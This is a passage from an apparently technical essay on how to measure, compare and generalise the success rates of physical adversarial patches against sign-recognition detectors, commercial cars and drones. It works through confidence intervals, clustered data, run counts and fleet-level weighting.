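| SIB | 60.5% | 84.5% | 87.1% |
| FTE | 98.8% | 98.7% | 47.5% |

The first two columns of rates nearly match for RP2 and FTE but differ by 24 points for SIB. Wang and colleagues suggest that the settings used to design the patterns and the images used to make them robust may have differed. A rebuilt attack can therefore be stronger than the original. Either a low or a high rate for a rebuilt attack may result from choices the original paper didn't report.

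SIB's results varied much more between the team's own two studies. In 2023, they tested the SIB researchers' own images on YOLO v3. In 2024, they tested SIB on YOLO v3 again, presumably with their rebuilt version of the attack. The table shows how often the detector missed the sign.

| Distance | 2023, shared images | 2024, rebuilt attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m (2023: 4–5 m) | 6.3% | 84.6% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 56.6% |
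| 10–15 m | 0% | 82.0% |
| 15–20 m | 9.6% | 99.2% |
| 20–25 m | 61.8% | 100% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 29.6% | 87.1% |

This difference affects the finding that published attacks caused no STOP sign violations in simulation, because the simulation used the 2023 rates. At 30 mph, the car has to detect the sign while it is still more than 15 metres away. With the 2024 rates, the detector would detect the sign in fewer than 1% of frames between 15 and 20 metres and in none beyond 20 metres, so the simulated car would probably have run it.

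A difference between copies of the detector is a likely reason for the gap. Two copies of YOLO v3 have the same structure but can have different internal values if developers train them separately. The SIB researchers designed their images on their own copy. If the 2023 team used another copy, its supposedly white-box test was a transfer test. In 2024, the team could design the pattern on the same copy that it tested.

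In 2023, Wang and colleagues found that the SIB images had an average success rate of only 5.2% against Faster R-CNN, the type of detector they were made for. Their explanation is that the Faster R-CNN they used, which came from the public toolbox MMDetection, may differ from the original researchers' version. To identify its target, a study therefore has to name the type of detector and also publish the exact model file or say where to download it.

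Woo and Lee came closer to the original results when they rebuilt the attack on overhead images. On digital pictures of the street, their roof patch reduced the objectness score by 72.6%, against 71.2% in the 2021 study, and their strips reduced it by 85.5%, against 81.4%. Results for the random control strips differed more. In simulated weather, these strips reduced the score by 29.1% in 2021 but only 10.7% in 2026, so even a control pattern may need to be tested in several random versions.

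The table of physical results in the 2026 paper has the same values as the 2021 table, which its caption credits, and the numbers of video frames also match. A review that counted the printed tests in both papers as separate evidence would count the same videos twice.

### What else separates published rates

Studies may use the same term for different levels of attacker knowledge. Jia and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know how the victim's sign recognition works, which suggests a transfer attack. But they designed their patterns on YOLO v5 and took most of their measurements on it, so the 96.48% from their driving test is a white-box rate. When they transferred the patterns to other models, the hiding attack succeeded between 71.02% (RetinaNet) and 97.64% (CenterNet) of the time, and the appearing attack between 11.94% and 54.73%.

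The success rate also depends on which wrong label the attack aims for. Some wrong speed limits are presumably easier to produce than others, so a rate measured on one pair of labels cannot represent all possible pairs. Jia and colleagues tried to make a limit of 40 read as 60, while their appearing attack aimed for a limit of 5.

Selective reporting also raises published rates. Teams have little reason to publish failed attacks, and those that choose attacks for a later comparison usually pick the strongest, as Wang and colleagues did in both studies. High early results are often partly luck, so some of the fall from 51.6% to 6.67% on commercial cars would probably have happened even if the cars were no harder to fool than academic models.

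Researchers may also omit results without meaning to mislead. Jia and colleagues recorded more than 1,000 video clips but didn't have space for all the results in their paper, so they put more of them on a website. Readers who see only the paper cannot check whether the combinations in it are typical.

Rates measured on older detectors are harder to apply to current systems. Woo and Lee's 2026 study used YOLO v3, a 2018 detector, partly because it outputs an explicit objectness score, which their attack tries to lower and their main metric measures. The metric does not work for detectors without such a score, so a reader who wants to know whether newer detectors are safer needs a different measure.

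A detector's failure to find objects even without an attack can also distort transfer rates. Jia and colleagues say that some attacks transferred badly to RetinaNet and CenterNet because these detectors are poor at detecting small signs. But under their rule for hiding attacks, the 97.64% success rate on CenterNet means that it detected the clean sign in at least 97.64% of frames, which does not fit that explanation. Perhaps the team counted every missed sign as a success, even if the detector would have missed a clean one too.

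### When two rates can be compared

Two success rates can be compared if they measure the same quantity and each test measures it accurately. They measure the same quantity if the tests match in everything that defines the rate except the factor being compared. To compare two attacks, for example, researchers need the same target, test conditions, and definitions of success and of a trial. A test is accurate if it records a success when, and only when, the failure described in the study occurs.

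Jia and colleagues' driving test and the 2024 STOP-sign test by Wang and colleagues appear to use the same measure, the share of frames in which FTE hid a sign from YOLO v5 within 30 metres. But one rate is 96.48% and the other is 47.5%.

| Part | Jia and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | original version, 40 km/h sign | rebuilt version, STOP sign |
| Target | YOLO v5 trained on Chinese road signs | YOLO v5 for STOP signs, from its official website |
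| Conditions | 0–30 m, up to 30° to either side, sunny, 20–30 km/h | 0–30 m, outdoors |
| Success event | clean sign found and altered sign missed, threshold 0.25 | sign missed |
| Trial | one frame, all frames pooled | one frame, average of six distance ranges |

The two rates do not meet the first condition, so the difference between them does not show that FTE is weaker than its inventors claimed. A poor copy of the attack is an unlikely explanation, because the rebuilt version reached 98.7% in the original set-up. Distance can be ruled out because it was the same for both rates. The averaging method can be ruled out too, because at a constant speed, pooling all frames gives each metre about the same weight as averaging six equal ranges. The difference could still come from the type of sign, the detector's training, the threshold or the way the teams filmed. Wang and colleagues could narrow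 these down by filming the rebuilt speed-limit sign exactly as they filmed the STOP sign.

Success rates are usually safer to compare within one study than between studies, because the test conditions can be kept the same. In 2023, for example, Wang and colleagues compared the original RP2 attack with their redesigned version using the same detector, camera positions and simulated car.

Even within one study, two measures can rank the same attacks differently. Woo and Lee designed some patches on ordinary images and others on images with simulated weather. They compared the two methods for three layouts, each tested with and without added weather. In all six comparisons, the patches designed without weather reduced the objectness score more, but those designed with weather reduced the detector's accuracy more. Woo and Lee conclude from the objectness scores that designing patches with weather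 does not help the attacker. The accuracy results support the opposite conclusion, and accuracy is closer to what a user of the detector would notice.

The table lists what a study must publish so that others can compare its rate with their own. The examples use the earlier plan for testing a patched STOP sign, with 20 approaches per group.

| Item | What to publish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | image file, printed size and material, attacker's knowledge, number of designs tried | best of 12 patches, designed on a named surrogate |
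| Target | exact model file or product version, training data if known, threshold and settings | 2026 car, software version and braking mode |
| Conditions | distance, angle, height, speed, light, weather and camera | 45 m to the stop line, 25 mph, sign at 2 m, light measured in lux |
| Choice of conditions | grid, random sample or search, with the weights behind any average | one fixed condition, no average |
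| Success event | a rule that two people would apply in the same way | front bumper crosses the line before the car has stopped |
| Trial | start, end and reasons for discarding a run | one approach, discarded if another car intervenes |
| Results | successes and trials in each condition, with the patch, a clean sign and a control pattern | 7 of 20, 0 of 20 and 1 of 20 |

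## How many runs are needed and how uncertain the rate is

A patch that makes a car run a STOP sign in 7 of 20 approaches has a measured success rate of 35%, but another 20 approaches under the same conditions might easily give 4 successes or 10. The true rate is the share of successes in an endless series of such runs. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the count, and this range is wide with the few runs typical in this field.

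### The exact interval

The Clopper-Pearson interval, also called the exact binomial interval, has two limits. For k successes in n runs at 95% confidence, they are:

- the upper limit, the true rate at which k or fewer successes would occur only 2.5% of the time
- the lower limit, the true rate at which k or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time

With no successes, the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent runs all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.025 gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.025^(1/n), which is 71% for three runs and 31% for ten. By symmetry, three successes in three runs give a lower limit of 0.025^(1/3), or 29%.

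| Test | Successes | Measured rate | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either attack on the car of Jia and colleagues | 1 of 1 | 100% | 2.5–100% |
| Each of the 28 failed cells on commercial cars | 0 of 3 | 0% | 0–71% |
| Each of the two successful cells on car C2 | 3 of 3 | 100% | 29–100% |
| An original hiding attack at one speed in simulation | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–31% |
| Umbrella against the DJI Neo, within 0.5 m | 6 of 10 | 60% | 26–88% |
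| Umbrella against the HoverAir X1, within 0.5 m | 8 of 10 | 80% | 44–97% |
| The invented STOP-sign test | 7 of 20 | 35% | 15–59% |

The intervals for the two drones overlap so much that ten flights each cannot tell us which one is easier to pull in.

The simpler formula that textbooks often teach, r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the measured rate, is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If all ten runs fail, for example, the interval shrinks to a single point at zero, which wrongly implies that the attack can never succeed. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, reject such approximations for this reason. They use exact limits to test control software whose buyer cannot look inside it. An outsider testing a commercial car is in much the same position.

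The Wilson interval is another common choice. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on robot control, lists this interval for every possible result of ten trials, including 0 to 28% for no successes. It is a little narrower than the exact interval, which contains the true rate at least 95% of the time whatever that rate is, because it is designed to contain the true rate about 95% of the time on average.

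These formulas all assume that runs are independent and have the same chance of success. GS and colleagues ensure this by resetting the simulator and drawing a new starting state and new noise for every run. In a test on the roof of a parking structure, every run uses the same print and car on the same afternoon, so the interval applies only to that print, car and afternoon.

### Three runs that all agree

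In their 2024 study of commercial cars, Wang and colleagues write that they cannot compute statistical significance for individual cells because all three runs in each cell gave the same result. They have in mind tests such as the t-test, which divide by the standard deviation of the results, and here that is zero. The exact interval can still be computed, because it needs only the number of successes, k, and the number of runs, n. So can the binomial test, which the same paper uses for its overall rate.

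They also argue that when every run gives the same result, that result confirms the hypothesis it matches. Three failures in three runs match a true success rate of zero, but an attack that works 30% of the time also fails all three runs in 34% of such tests, and one that works half the time does so in 12.5%.

Their other argument is that each drive gives the car many chances to detect the sign, so three identical results are stronger evidence than three coin tosses would be. This is somewhat convincing for the two successful cells, because C2 remembers signs and drove at 5 mph, so the pattern had to prevent detection many times in every run. The argument is weak for the 28 failed cells, because a single detection could put the sign on the display, and nobody could see how well the pattern worked during the rest of the approach.

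The practical reason for stopping at three runs is more convincing. Somebody had to drive past the sign, circle back and change the patterns by hand, so three runs with each of 14 signs took over two hours per car model. Wang and colleagues estimate that 30 runs per sign would take at least ten hours, by which time the light would have changed completely. They tested only between 1 and 4 pm, so ten hours would mean at least four afternoons. That would be hard to arrange with borrowed cars, although using several sunny afternoons within the same light limits would also have kept one day's conditions from deciding the result. Thirty runs is only a rule of thumb for tests that rely on the normal distribution, and ten would already have lowered the upper limit on the success rate from 71% to 31% for a cell in which every run failed.

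The paper reports p < 0.02 from four tests for the overall rate of 6.67%, but it does not state the null hypothesis. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The reported values are consistent with a null hypothesis that the true success rate is zero. With 6 successes in 90 runs, treated as independent, a z-test against zero gives p = 0.011, and the t-test and the Wilcoxon test give about 0.014.

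A z-test of whether the success rate is zero adds nothing, since one genuine success already shows that it isn't. The result also depends on using runs as the unit of counting, and the same test gives p = 0.14 if we count the 30 cells instead.

The published average of 51.6% would have been a more useful null hypothesis. If each cell independently had that chance of success, two or fewer of the 30 would succeed in about one in five million experiments.

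### Four hundred frames from one pass

Wang and colleagues' 2023 study, which combined filmed signs with simulation, based each detection rate on at least 400 video frames. For 400 independent trials, the margin of error around a rate of 50% is about 5 percentage points. But neighbouring frames are not independent. They show the same print in the same light from almost the same place, so each extra frame adds very little information.

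Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation ρ. It is 0 if two frames from the same pass are no more alike than two frames from different passes, and 1 if all frames in a pass agree. With m frames per pass, the design effect is

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

and the N frames carry as much information about the general rate as N/D independent ones. For 400 frames from one pass and a ρ of 0.5, D is 200.5, which leaves about two independent observations. One miss in two gives an exact interval from 1% to 99%. A faster camera would not help, because a single pass can never be worth more than 1/ρ observations.

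More passes do help, even with the same total number of frames:

| 400 frames filmed as | Independent observations, ρ = 0.1 | Independent observations, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pass of 400 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 passes of 40 | 82 | 20 |
| 40 passes of 10 | 211 | 73 |

The value of 0.5 for ρ is an assumption. A tester with only one pass cannot estimate ρ, because the data don't show how passes differ. The 400 frames give a precise estimate of the miss rate in that one video but a poor estimate of the rate on the next drive.

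This uncertainty carries over into the simulation. The ten simulated runs per cell were independent of one another, but they all used the same rates measured from film. Ten thousand runs would make the confidence interval very narrow but would not correct any error in those rates.

A dataset's size isn't enough to show that a result is statistically significant. Significance also depends on how large the difference is and on how many separate scenes the items come from, but some papers rely on size alone. In response to a checklist question about significance, *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) states that its results are statistically significant because its datasets have more than 150 items.

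*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), which tests attacks on the detection of parked vehicles from above, handles the problem better because it treats repeated views of one vehicle as related. It calculates a 95% interval with a bootstrap over vehicles, which draws vehicles at random from the tested ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the rate many times, with a new draw each time. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting rates.

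The bootstrap had only three vehicles to draw from. The probability that all three draws pick the vehicle with the lowest result is 1/27, or 3.7%, and the same is true for the vehicle with the highest. That is more than the 2.5% cut off at each end, so the interval runs from the lowest vehicle's result to the highest.

The paper calls these intervals conservative because they can exclude zero only if the attack works on each of the three vehicles. I think they are too narrow for any claim about other vehicles. If each vehicle's effect is equally likely to be above or below the true average, all three will be on the same side of it 25% of the time, so the interval will miss the average that often instead of 5% of the time.

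### Two successes on the same car and sign

The 30 test cells on commercial cars have the same problem at a higher level. Both successes were on C2's STOP-sign recognition, and six cells share that pairing of car and sign. The interval depends on what we count:

| Unit | Successes | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 6 of 90 | 2.5–13.9% |
| Cell | 2 of 30 | 0.8–22.1% |
| Pairing of car and sign that at least one pattern defeated | 1 of 5 | 0.5–71.6% |
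| Car model that at least one pattern defeated | 1 of 4 | 0.6–80.6% |

The first row understates the uncertainty. The three runs in each cell always agreed, so the data give no reason to count the 90 runs as more than 30 observations.

Even 30 may overstate the number of independent cells. A standard estimate of ρ, based on the variation between and within the five pairings, is 0.2. With six cells per pairing, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2, so the 30 cells are equivalent to 15 independent ones. This estimate is rough because it rests on only two successes, both in the same pairing. If successes fell in random cells, two would share a pairing 17% of the time (5 of the 29 remaining cells), so this may be a coincidence.

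Even after this correction, chance is an unlikely explanation for the fall from the published 51.6%. If each of 15 independent cells had a 51.6% chance of success, one success or none would occur about once in 3,000 experiments.

The last two rows apply to an attacker who can try all six patterns, and for them the data rule out very few possible success rates. The intervals are also calculated as if the four car models were a random sample, but the team used the ones it could borrow or rent.

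### Picking the best of many designs

Suppose a team tests twenty attack designs three times each, and every design has a true success rate of 30%. A given design has a 0.3³, or 2.7%, chance of succeeding in all three runs. The chance that at least one of the twenty does so is 1 − 0.973^20, or 42%. The team might then publish a 100% success rate for a design that will work in only about 30% of later runs.

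If a perfect score were due to luck, a reader who saw all twenty results would probably notice. On average, about seven designs would have no successes, nine would have one and four would have two, and a perfect score would appear in roughly every second experiment. No cell for the commercial cars had one or two successes, so luck is a poor explanation for the two perfect scores on C2. We can judge this only because Wang and colleagues published every cell.

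The lower limit of 29% for those two cells still needs a correction because they stand out among 30 cells. The simplest one, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of cells, which lowers the limit to 9%.

Doing new runs is better than applying a correction. The original tests took roughly three minutes per run. At that pace, the team could drive C2 past each of the two successful patterns and a clean STOP sign 20 times each in about three hours. If a pattern succeeded in all 20 new runs, the lower limit on its success rate would rise to 83%.

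An attacker can also try several times, but the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is different from the success rate per run. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Comparison requires valid measurement* about attacks on language models, where some studies count a success if any of many attempts works. If a design succeeds in 30% of runs, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds is 66%. Both figures are legitimate, but they measure different things, and adding confidence intervals does not make them comparable.

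### How many runs to plan

If an attack never succeeds in n runs, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that its success rate is below p when (1 − p)^n is at most 0.05. For a limit of 1%, that takes 299 runs. The limit is roughly 3/n, so 300 runs without a success give a limit of about 1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, also gives 299 runs for safety tests of language models and traces the bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

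| Claim | Runs, if none succeeds | Time at 3 minutes per run | Runs, if one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate below 30% | 9 | half an hour | 14 |
| Rate below 10% | 29 | 1.5 hours | 46 |
| Rate below 5% | 59 | 3 hours | 93 |
| Rate below 1% | 299 | 15 hours | 473 |

These limits are one-sided, so the whole 5% error is on the side that matters for the claim. The two-sided interval used above would require 368 runs for the last row. Testers should decide before testing how many successes they will accept, because adding runs in response to a successful attack raises the chance of a false claim.

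Kaur's calculation assumes roughly independent trials, so 299 drives past one print on one afternoon would not support a claim about other prints or other weather.

A test with no successful attacks also gives little information about how far below the limit the rate lies. By Kaur's formula, shifting the odds tenfold towards a rate of 0.5% and away from 1% takes 458 trials without a success.

The opposite claim, that an attack works at least a certain share of the time, needs a lower limit. By symmetry, 29 successes in 29 runs support a rate above 90%. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) develops a way to set lower limits on robot performance with a chosen precision, using as few runs as possible. This would suit tests where every run requires driving a real car.

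If an attack succeeds about half the time, estimating its success rate with a margin of error of ±10 percentage points takes about 96 independent runs. A margin of ±5 points takes about 384.

Comparing two success rates takes more runs than many testers expect. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives an example in which one robot controller succeeds in 15 of 18 attempts and another in 11 of 17. These results are compatible with equal true rates, but the same percentages from ten times as many attempts would not be. A tester needs about 42 runs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 60%.

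Fisher's exact test works well for small groups. It calculates how often chance would split the successes at least as unevenly between two groups if both had the same true rate. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) uses it to compare an attack by one pedestrian with a coordinated attack by several, with ten simulated runs per condition. If one of two groups of ten has no successes, the other needs at least five for a two-sided p-value below 0.05. With three runs per group, even three successes against none gives p = 0.10. In the invented STOP-sign test, the patch succeeded in 7 of 20 runs and the control pattern in 1 of 20, which gives p = 0.044, just below 0.05.

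### Pairing each attack with an unattacked run

Testers can use fewer runs if they pair each attacked run with an unattacked one made a few minutes earlier or later. The two runs share the same light, traffic and state of the car, so differences in these conditions don't affect the comparison.

If the car stops at both the patched and the clean stop sign, or runs both, the pair doesn't show whether the patch made a difference, so only pairs with different outcomes count. A patch with no effect would be equally likely to produce either kind of unequal pair. Six unequal pairs in which the car runs only the patched sign therefore give a two-sided p-value of 2 × 0.5^6, or 0.03, while five give 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The order within each pair should be random, because otherwise the same sign would always be tested later, when the sun is lower.

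Nguyen and colleagues let their small robot drive normally for five seconds before the attack in each run, so each run included its own comparison. This removes the effect of differences between runs, such as a slightly different starting position. But the attack always came second, so a change that would have happened without it, perhaps because the robot reached a harder part of the track, would look like an effect of the attack. Comparing the same two periods in their ten runs without an attack can reveal such a change.

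### Runs inside cells inside vehicles

A multilevel model analyses all the runs together while keeping track of which cell and vehicle each one belongs to. It usually works with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because these can take any value while a rate has to stay between 0 and 1:

log(p/(1 − p)) = overall average + vehicle effect + cell effect

If the overall average corresponds to a 20% success rate, a vehicle effect of +1 raises the rate to 40% for a typical cell on that vehicle, and a cell effect of +1 raises it further to 65% for one particular pattern. The model estimates the overall average and how widely the two kinds of effects vary. It also pulls extreme results from small cells towards the average for their vehicle, so three successes in three runs might become an estimate of 70% instead of 100%. The pull is stronger when the other cells on that vehicle have similar success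 rates.

The same structure helps with planning. If we measure the variation directly in percentage points, with V vehicles, C cells per vehicle and R runs per cell, the variance of the average success rate is roughly

σ²(vehicles)/V + σ²(cells)/(VC) + σ²(runs)/(VCR)

where each σ is the standard deviation at that level. More runs reduce only the last term. In an invented case, the standard deviations are 15 points for vehicles, 20 for cells and 40 for runs:

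| Vehicles | Cells per vehicle | Runs per cell | Total runs | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 72 | 9.8 points |
| 4 | 6 | 30 | 720 | 8.7 points |
| 8 | 6 | 3 | 144 | 6.9 points |

Ten times as many runs on the same four vehicles achieve less than adding four more vehicles with three runs per cell.

Testing four vehicles gives only a rough idea of how much vehicles differ, and so of how an untested vehicle model would respond. The commercial results are also hard to analyze because every cell had either no successes or three. Such data are too limited to distinguish an 80% success rate in a cell from a 100% rate, and the statistical model's estimate of the variation between cells can grow without limit. An analyst would have to assume a plausible range for that variation and report how much the results change under a different assumption.

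## From tested systems to the systems in use

When Wang and colleagues tested commercial sign recognition in 2024, they drove four recent car models at 5 mph on one rooftop. Regulators want to know about millions of cars of all ages on ordinary roads. More runs on the same four models would measure the attacks' success rates on those models more precisely, but would not show how often the attacks succeed on any other car.

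### Which vehicles, encounters and attackers

To apply a success rate to machines in use, researchers first have to define the deployed population: all the vehicles or drones the rate should describe, with their hardware and software versions. They also have to specify the encounters and the attackers. One possible definition is:

- vehicles: cars registered in the United States that can recognise STOP signs
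- software: the version installed in each car on 1 October 2026
- encounters: approaches to STOP signs at the speeds and in the weather in which they normally happen
- attackers: people who print a published pattern and cannot try it on the target car first

A change to any of these can change the rate. For example, two of the four tested models ignore STOP signs, so no pattern can hide a sign from them. Including such cars in the population lowers the rate without making any car safer.

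Official categories may be too broad for this purpose. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which sets international rules for approving vehicles' cybersecurity, counts cars as one vehicle type if they share the manufacturer's designation and the essential features of their electronics. The definition does not mention the software version, so two cars of the same type could respond differently to an adversarial patch if only one has received a software update.

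Drones are even more varied. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) covers aircraft under 55 pounds (25 kg), including drones that deliver blood to hospitals in Rwanda. It describes a wide range of manufacturers with no common standard for securing their products. The three consumer drones that followed a person towards an umbrella cannot represent all of these aircraft.

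Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues note that assumptions about an attacker's knowledge and abilities can substantially change how probable an attack is in practice. A white-box attack might work every time but be available only to the few people with access to the manufacturer's software.

### The chance of an attack and the chance of harm

The success rate is only one of four factors that determine the expected harm from attacks:

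expected harmful events = E × a × s × h

Here E is the number of encounters in a year, a is the share of them in which an attack is present, s is the success rate, and h is the share of successful attacks that cause harm. If the system sometimes fails without an attack, s should include only the failures the attack adds.

Suppose cars approach STOP signs a billion times a year, and an attacker has altered the sign in one approach out of a million, or 1,000 approaches. If the attack succeeds 10% of the time, cars miss the sign 100 times. If 5% of those misses end in a crash, the attacks cause five crashes a year.

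Testing can improve the estimate of s, but a is usually far more uncertain. If a, the share of attacked encounters, could be anything from one in ten million to one in 100,000, the expected number of crashes ranges from 0.5 to 50, and another hundred test drives would hardly narrow that range.

The number of attacked encounters also differs from the number of attackers. If 2,000 cars pass a junction each day, one patch there could account for all 1,000 attacked encounters in half a day. The crashes would all happen at that junction within hours, so somebody might notice and remove the patch.

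The factors are also not independent. An attacker who sees a pattern work is more likely to use it again, and others may copy it. A software fix that lowers s could therefore also lower a. Publicity about a reliable attack could raise a without changing s.

### What the 33.2% figure covers

Wang and colleagues use brand sales to estimate that their results generalise to at least 33.2% of the commercial sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. Carmakers sold about 15.6 million vehicles that year. The team looked for evidence of camera-based sign recognition at the 15 best-selling brands and found none for Chevrolet and Subaru. Excluding those two brands leaves about 13.3 million vehicles that might have had the feature.

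The team then added up all sales of Toyota, Nissan, Hyundai, Tesla and Mazda, the five brands from which the four tested models could have come. The total is 4.38 million, or about 33.0% of 13.3 million. The difference from the published 33.2% is probably due to rounding.

The first problem is that the team tested models from only four of these brands. Leaving out the untested brand reduces the share from 33.2% to between 18.8% and 30.3%, depending on which brand it is, which the team can't disclose under its agreement with the manufacturers.

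The calculation also treats all of a brand's sales as sales of the one model tested. Another model from the same brand may have a different camera, supplier or software version. If each tested model accounted for a quarter of its brand's sales, the tested models would make up 4.7 to 7.6% of the 13.3 million vehicles. The paper gives no sales for individual models, so the quarter is an invented figure.

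The words "at least" are not justified either, because Wang and colleagues count every car from the five brands as equipped with sign recognition. They reason that 13.3 million is the largest possible number of equipped vehicles, so a smaller true number would raise the five brands' share. But if only half of the five brands' cars had sign recognition and all the other brands' cars did, the share would fall to about 20%.

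Finally, the figure describes new cars sold in one year. If cars stayed in use for 15 years and sales were constant, one year's sales would make up about 7% of the cars on the road. Those new cars would make up a larger share of the cars with sign recognition, because many older cars lack it, but 33.2% is not an estimate of that share.

The sales figures do show that the reliable failure of car C2 occurred in a mainstream brand, since the four tested brands sold between 2.5 and 4.0 million cars in the United States in 2023. The sample is also broader than that of an earlier study, which tested a single Tesla model. Wang and colleagues use the same method to assign that study a share of at most 3.8%. If manufacturers stated which of their models use the same camera and software as the tested ones, researchers could calculate the share of cars that the tests actually cover.

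### Weighting the tested models

If every model in the population has a measured rate, the fleet rate is a weighted average like the earlier one over test conditions, but each model's weight is its share of the fleet. Here is an invented fleet of three models, in which model Z is a robotaxi that drives four times as much as the other two.

| Model | Success rate | Share of vehicles | Share of encounters |
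|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5% | 60% | 46% |
| Y | 20% | 30% | 23% |
| Z | 80% | 10% | 31% |
| Fleet rate | 35% (simple average) | 17% | 32% |

Weighting by vehicles estimates how often the attack would work on a car picked at random from the register. An estimate of the number of signs missed in a year should weight by share of encounters instead, because a car that drives more passes more signs.

The same method shows that the average over four tested models is a poor estimate of the rate across a fleet. The RP2 pattern that hid a STOP sign from C2 in every run and from no other model has a simple average success rate of 25%. If every car of a brand behaved like the tested model, the rate weighted by brand sales would be between 9% and 53%, depending on which of the five brands made C2 and which brand was not in the test.

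If the population includes only cars that recognise STOP signs, only models C1 and C2 are relevant. The simple average becomes 50%, and the weighted rate could be anywhere from 16% to 84%. All these calculations use the same pattern, cars and test results.

Weighting also shows which models testers should spend the most time on. If three attacks on a model all fail, its true success rate could still be as high as 71%, at the usual 95% confidence. That uncertainty alone could add 42 percentage points to the fleet rate for model X, which makes up 60% of the fleet, but only 7 for model Z.

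### Bounds when part of the fleet is untested

A weighted average requires a rate for every model, and outside researchers can rarely test them all. They can still calculate the lowest and highest possible fleet rates. If testers have covered a share T of the fleet and measured an average rate r there, the attack may never work on the rest or always work on it. The fleet rate R therefore satisfies

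T × r ≤ R ≤ T × r + (1 − T)

| Share of fleet tested | Rate in the tested part | Lowest fleet rate | Highest fleet rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| one third | 0% | 0% | 67% |
| one third | 10% | 3% | 70% |
| 80% | 10% | 8% | 28% |
| 95% | 10% | 9.5% | 14.5% |

Even if an attack never works in the tested third, the fleet rate could be anything from 0 to about 67%. The gap between the bounds is always 1 − T, so more runs on the tested models would not narrow it. The bounds also assume that r is known exactly. If the true rate in the tested third could be as high as 71%, the upper bound would rise from 67% to 90%.

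Even if all cars from the four brands behaved like the tested models, the tests by Wang and colleagues would cover at most 30.3% of the 13.3 million vehicles, so the bounds would be about 70 percentage points apart.

The bounds narrow if we assume that no untested model is worse than the worst tested one. For example, if the tested third of the fleet has an average rate of 10% and its worst model has a rate of 30%, the rate for the whole fleet can be no higher than about 23%. But the assumption needs support, such as a supplier's confirmation that the untested models use the same detector. It would not lower the upper bound for the commercial cars, because the worst tested model already failed every time.

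Choosing cars at random would work better than choosing popular models. If testers drew 59 cars at random from the register, ran the attack once on each and never succeeded, they could be 95% confident that the attack's success rate across the whole fleet was below 5% under the conditions they tested. The owners would have to cooperate, and those who refuse may drive different cars from those who agree.

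### Different failures behind the same rate

Fleets with the same average failure rate can face different dangers. If the rate is 10%, every car may fail in one attack out of ten, or a tenth of the cars may fail every time while the rest never do. Or all the cars may run the same software and one new pattern in ten may defeat it, in which case a given pattern works on the whole fleet or on none of it.

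| Event | Every car fails one time in ten | One car in ten fails every time | Same software, one pattern in ten defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 different cars pass one patch | about 100 fail | about 100 fail | none or all 1,000 fail |
| One car passes the patch ten times | 65% chance of at least one failure | 10% | 10% |
| The attacker repeats a successful attack on the same model | 10% chance of success | 100% | 100% |

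The figures assume that failures in the first fleet are independent and that encounters do not differ in any other way. The first two fleets look the same in the first row, so testers cannot distinguish them by attacking many cars once each and have to attack the same car several times.

The results for the commercial cars clearly resemble the second fleet more than the first. All six successes in the 90 runs fell into two test cells of three runs each. Six successes scattered at random over the runs would fill two cells in this way about once in 1.4 million experiments. The overall success rate of 6.67% would therefore badly mislead the owner of a C2 about that car, as it would the owner of a car that resisted every pattern.

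Such a failure can affect several brands if they share a supplier. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, requires companies to report certain crashes, and it lists the suppliers Mobileye, Bosch, Continental and Denso as well as carmakers. Such suppliers sell parts to more than one carmaker, so cars of different brands may have the same camera and detector. One carmaker may also buy from different suppliers for different models.

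Fleet shares by brand can therefore be misleading about how many different systems are in use. If ten brands used two systems in equal proportions, a pattern that defeated one system would affect half the fleet. Testing would also be cheaper, because tests of the two systems would cover all ten brands, provided that the carmakers had not changed the settings. UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to identify and manage risks from suppliers, so they should have the information needed to group brands by system, although outsiders generally do not.

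### Updates, other sensors, drivers and attackers

Cars and drones in use differ from tested ones in several ways that are known to raise or lower the success rate of attacks, though rarely by a known amount.

| Difference from the test | Usual effect on the success rate | When the effect may be absent or reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Newer software | lower for patterns designed against the old version | the update introduces a new weakness |
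| More types of sensor | lower | the attack affects all of them, or only one can detect the relevant feature |
| Map of signs and speed limits | lower | the map is out of date or the car has a false position |
| Attentive driver | lower for crashes, unchanged for detection errors | the driver relies on the display |
| Attacker who adapts | higher | the attacker cannot observe what works |

The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* lists continued cybersecurity and safety among the purposes of software updates. An update can quickly fix a failure that many cars share, but only in the cars that receive it. If an adversarial pattern always worked on a car model and a fix reached 70% of those cars, the attack's success rate across the model would fall to 30%, but the remaining cars would be as vulnerable as before.

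In cars with spatial memory, an update might lower the success rate of hiding attacks much more than that of appearing attacks. Wang and colleagues point out that a defence has to work only once per approach against hiding attacks, but throughout the approach against false signs.

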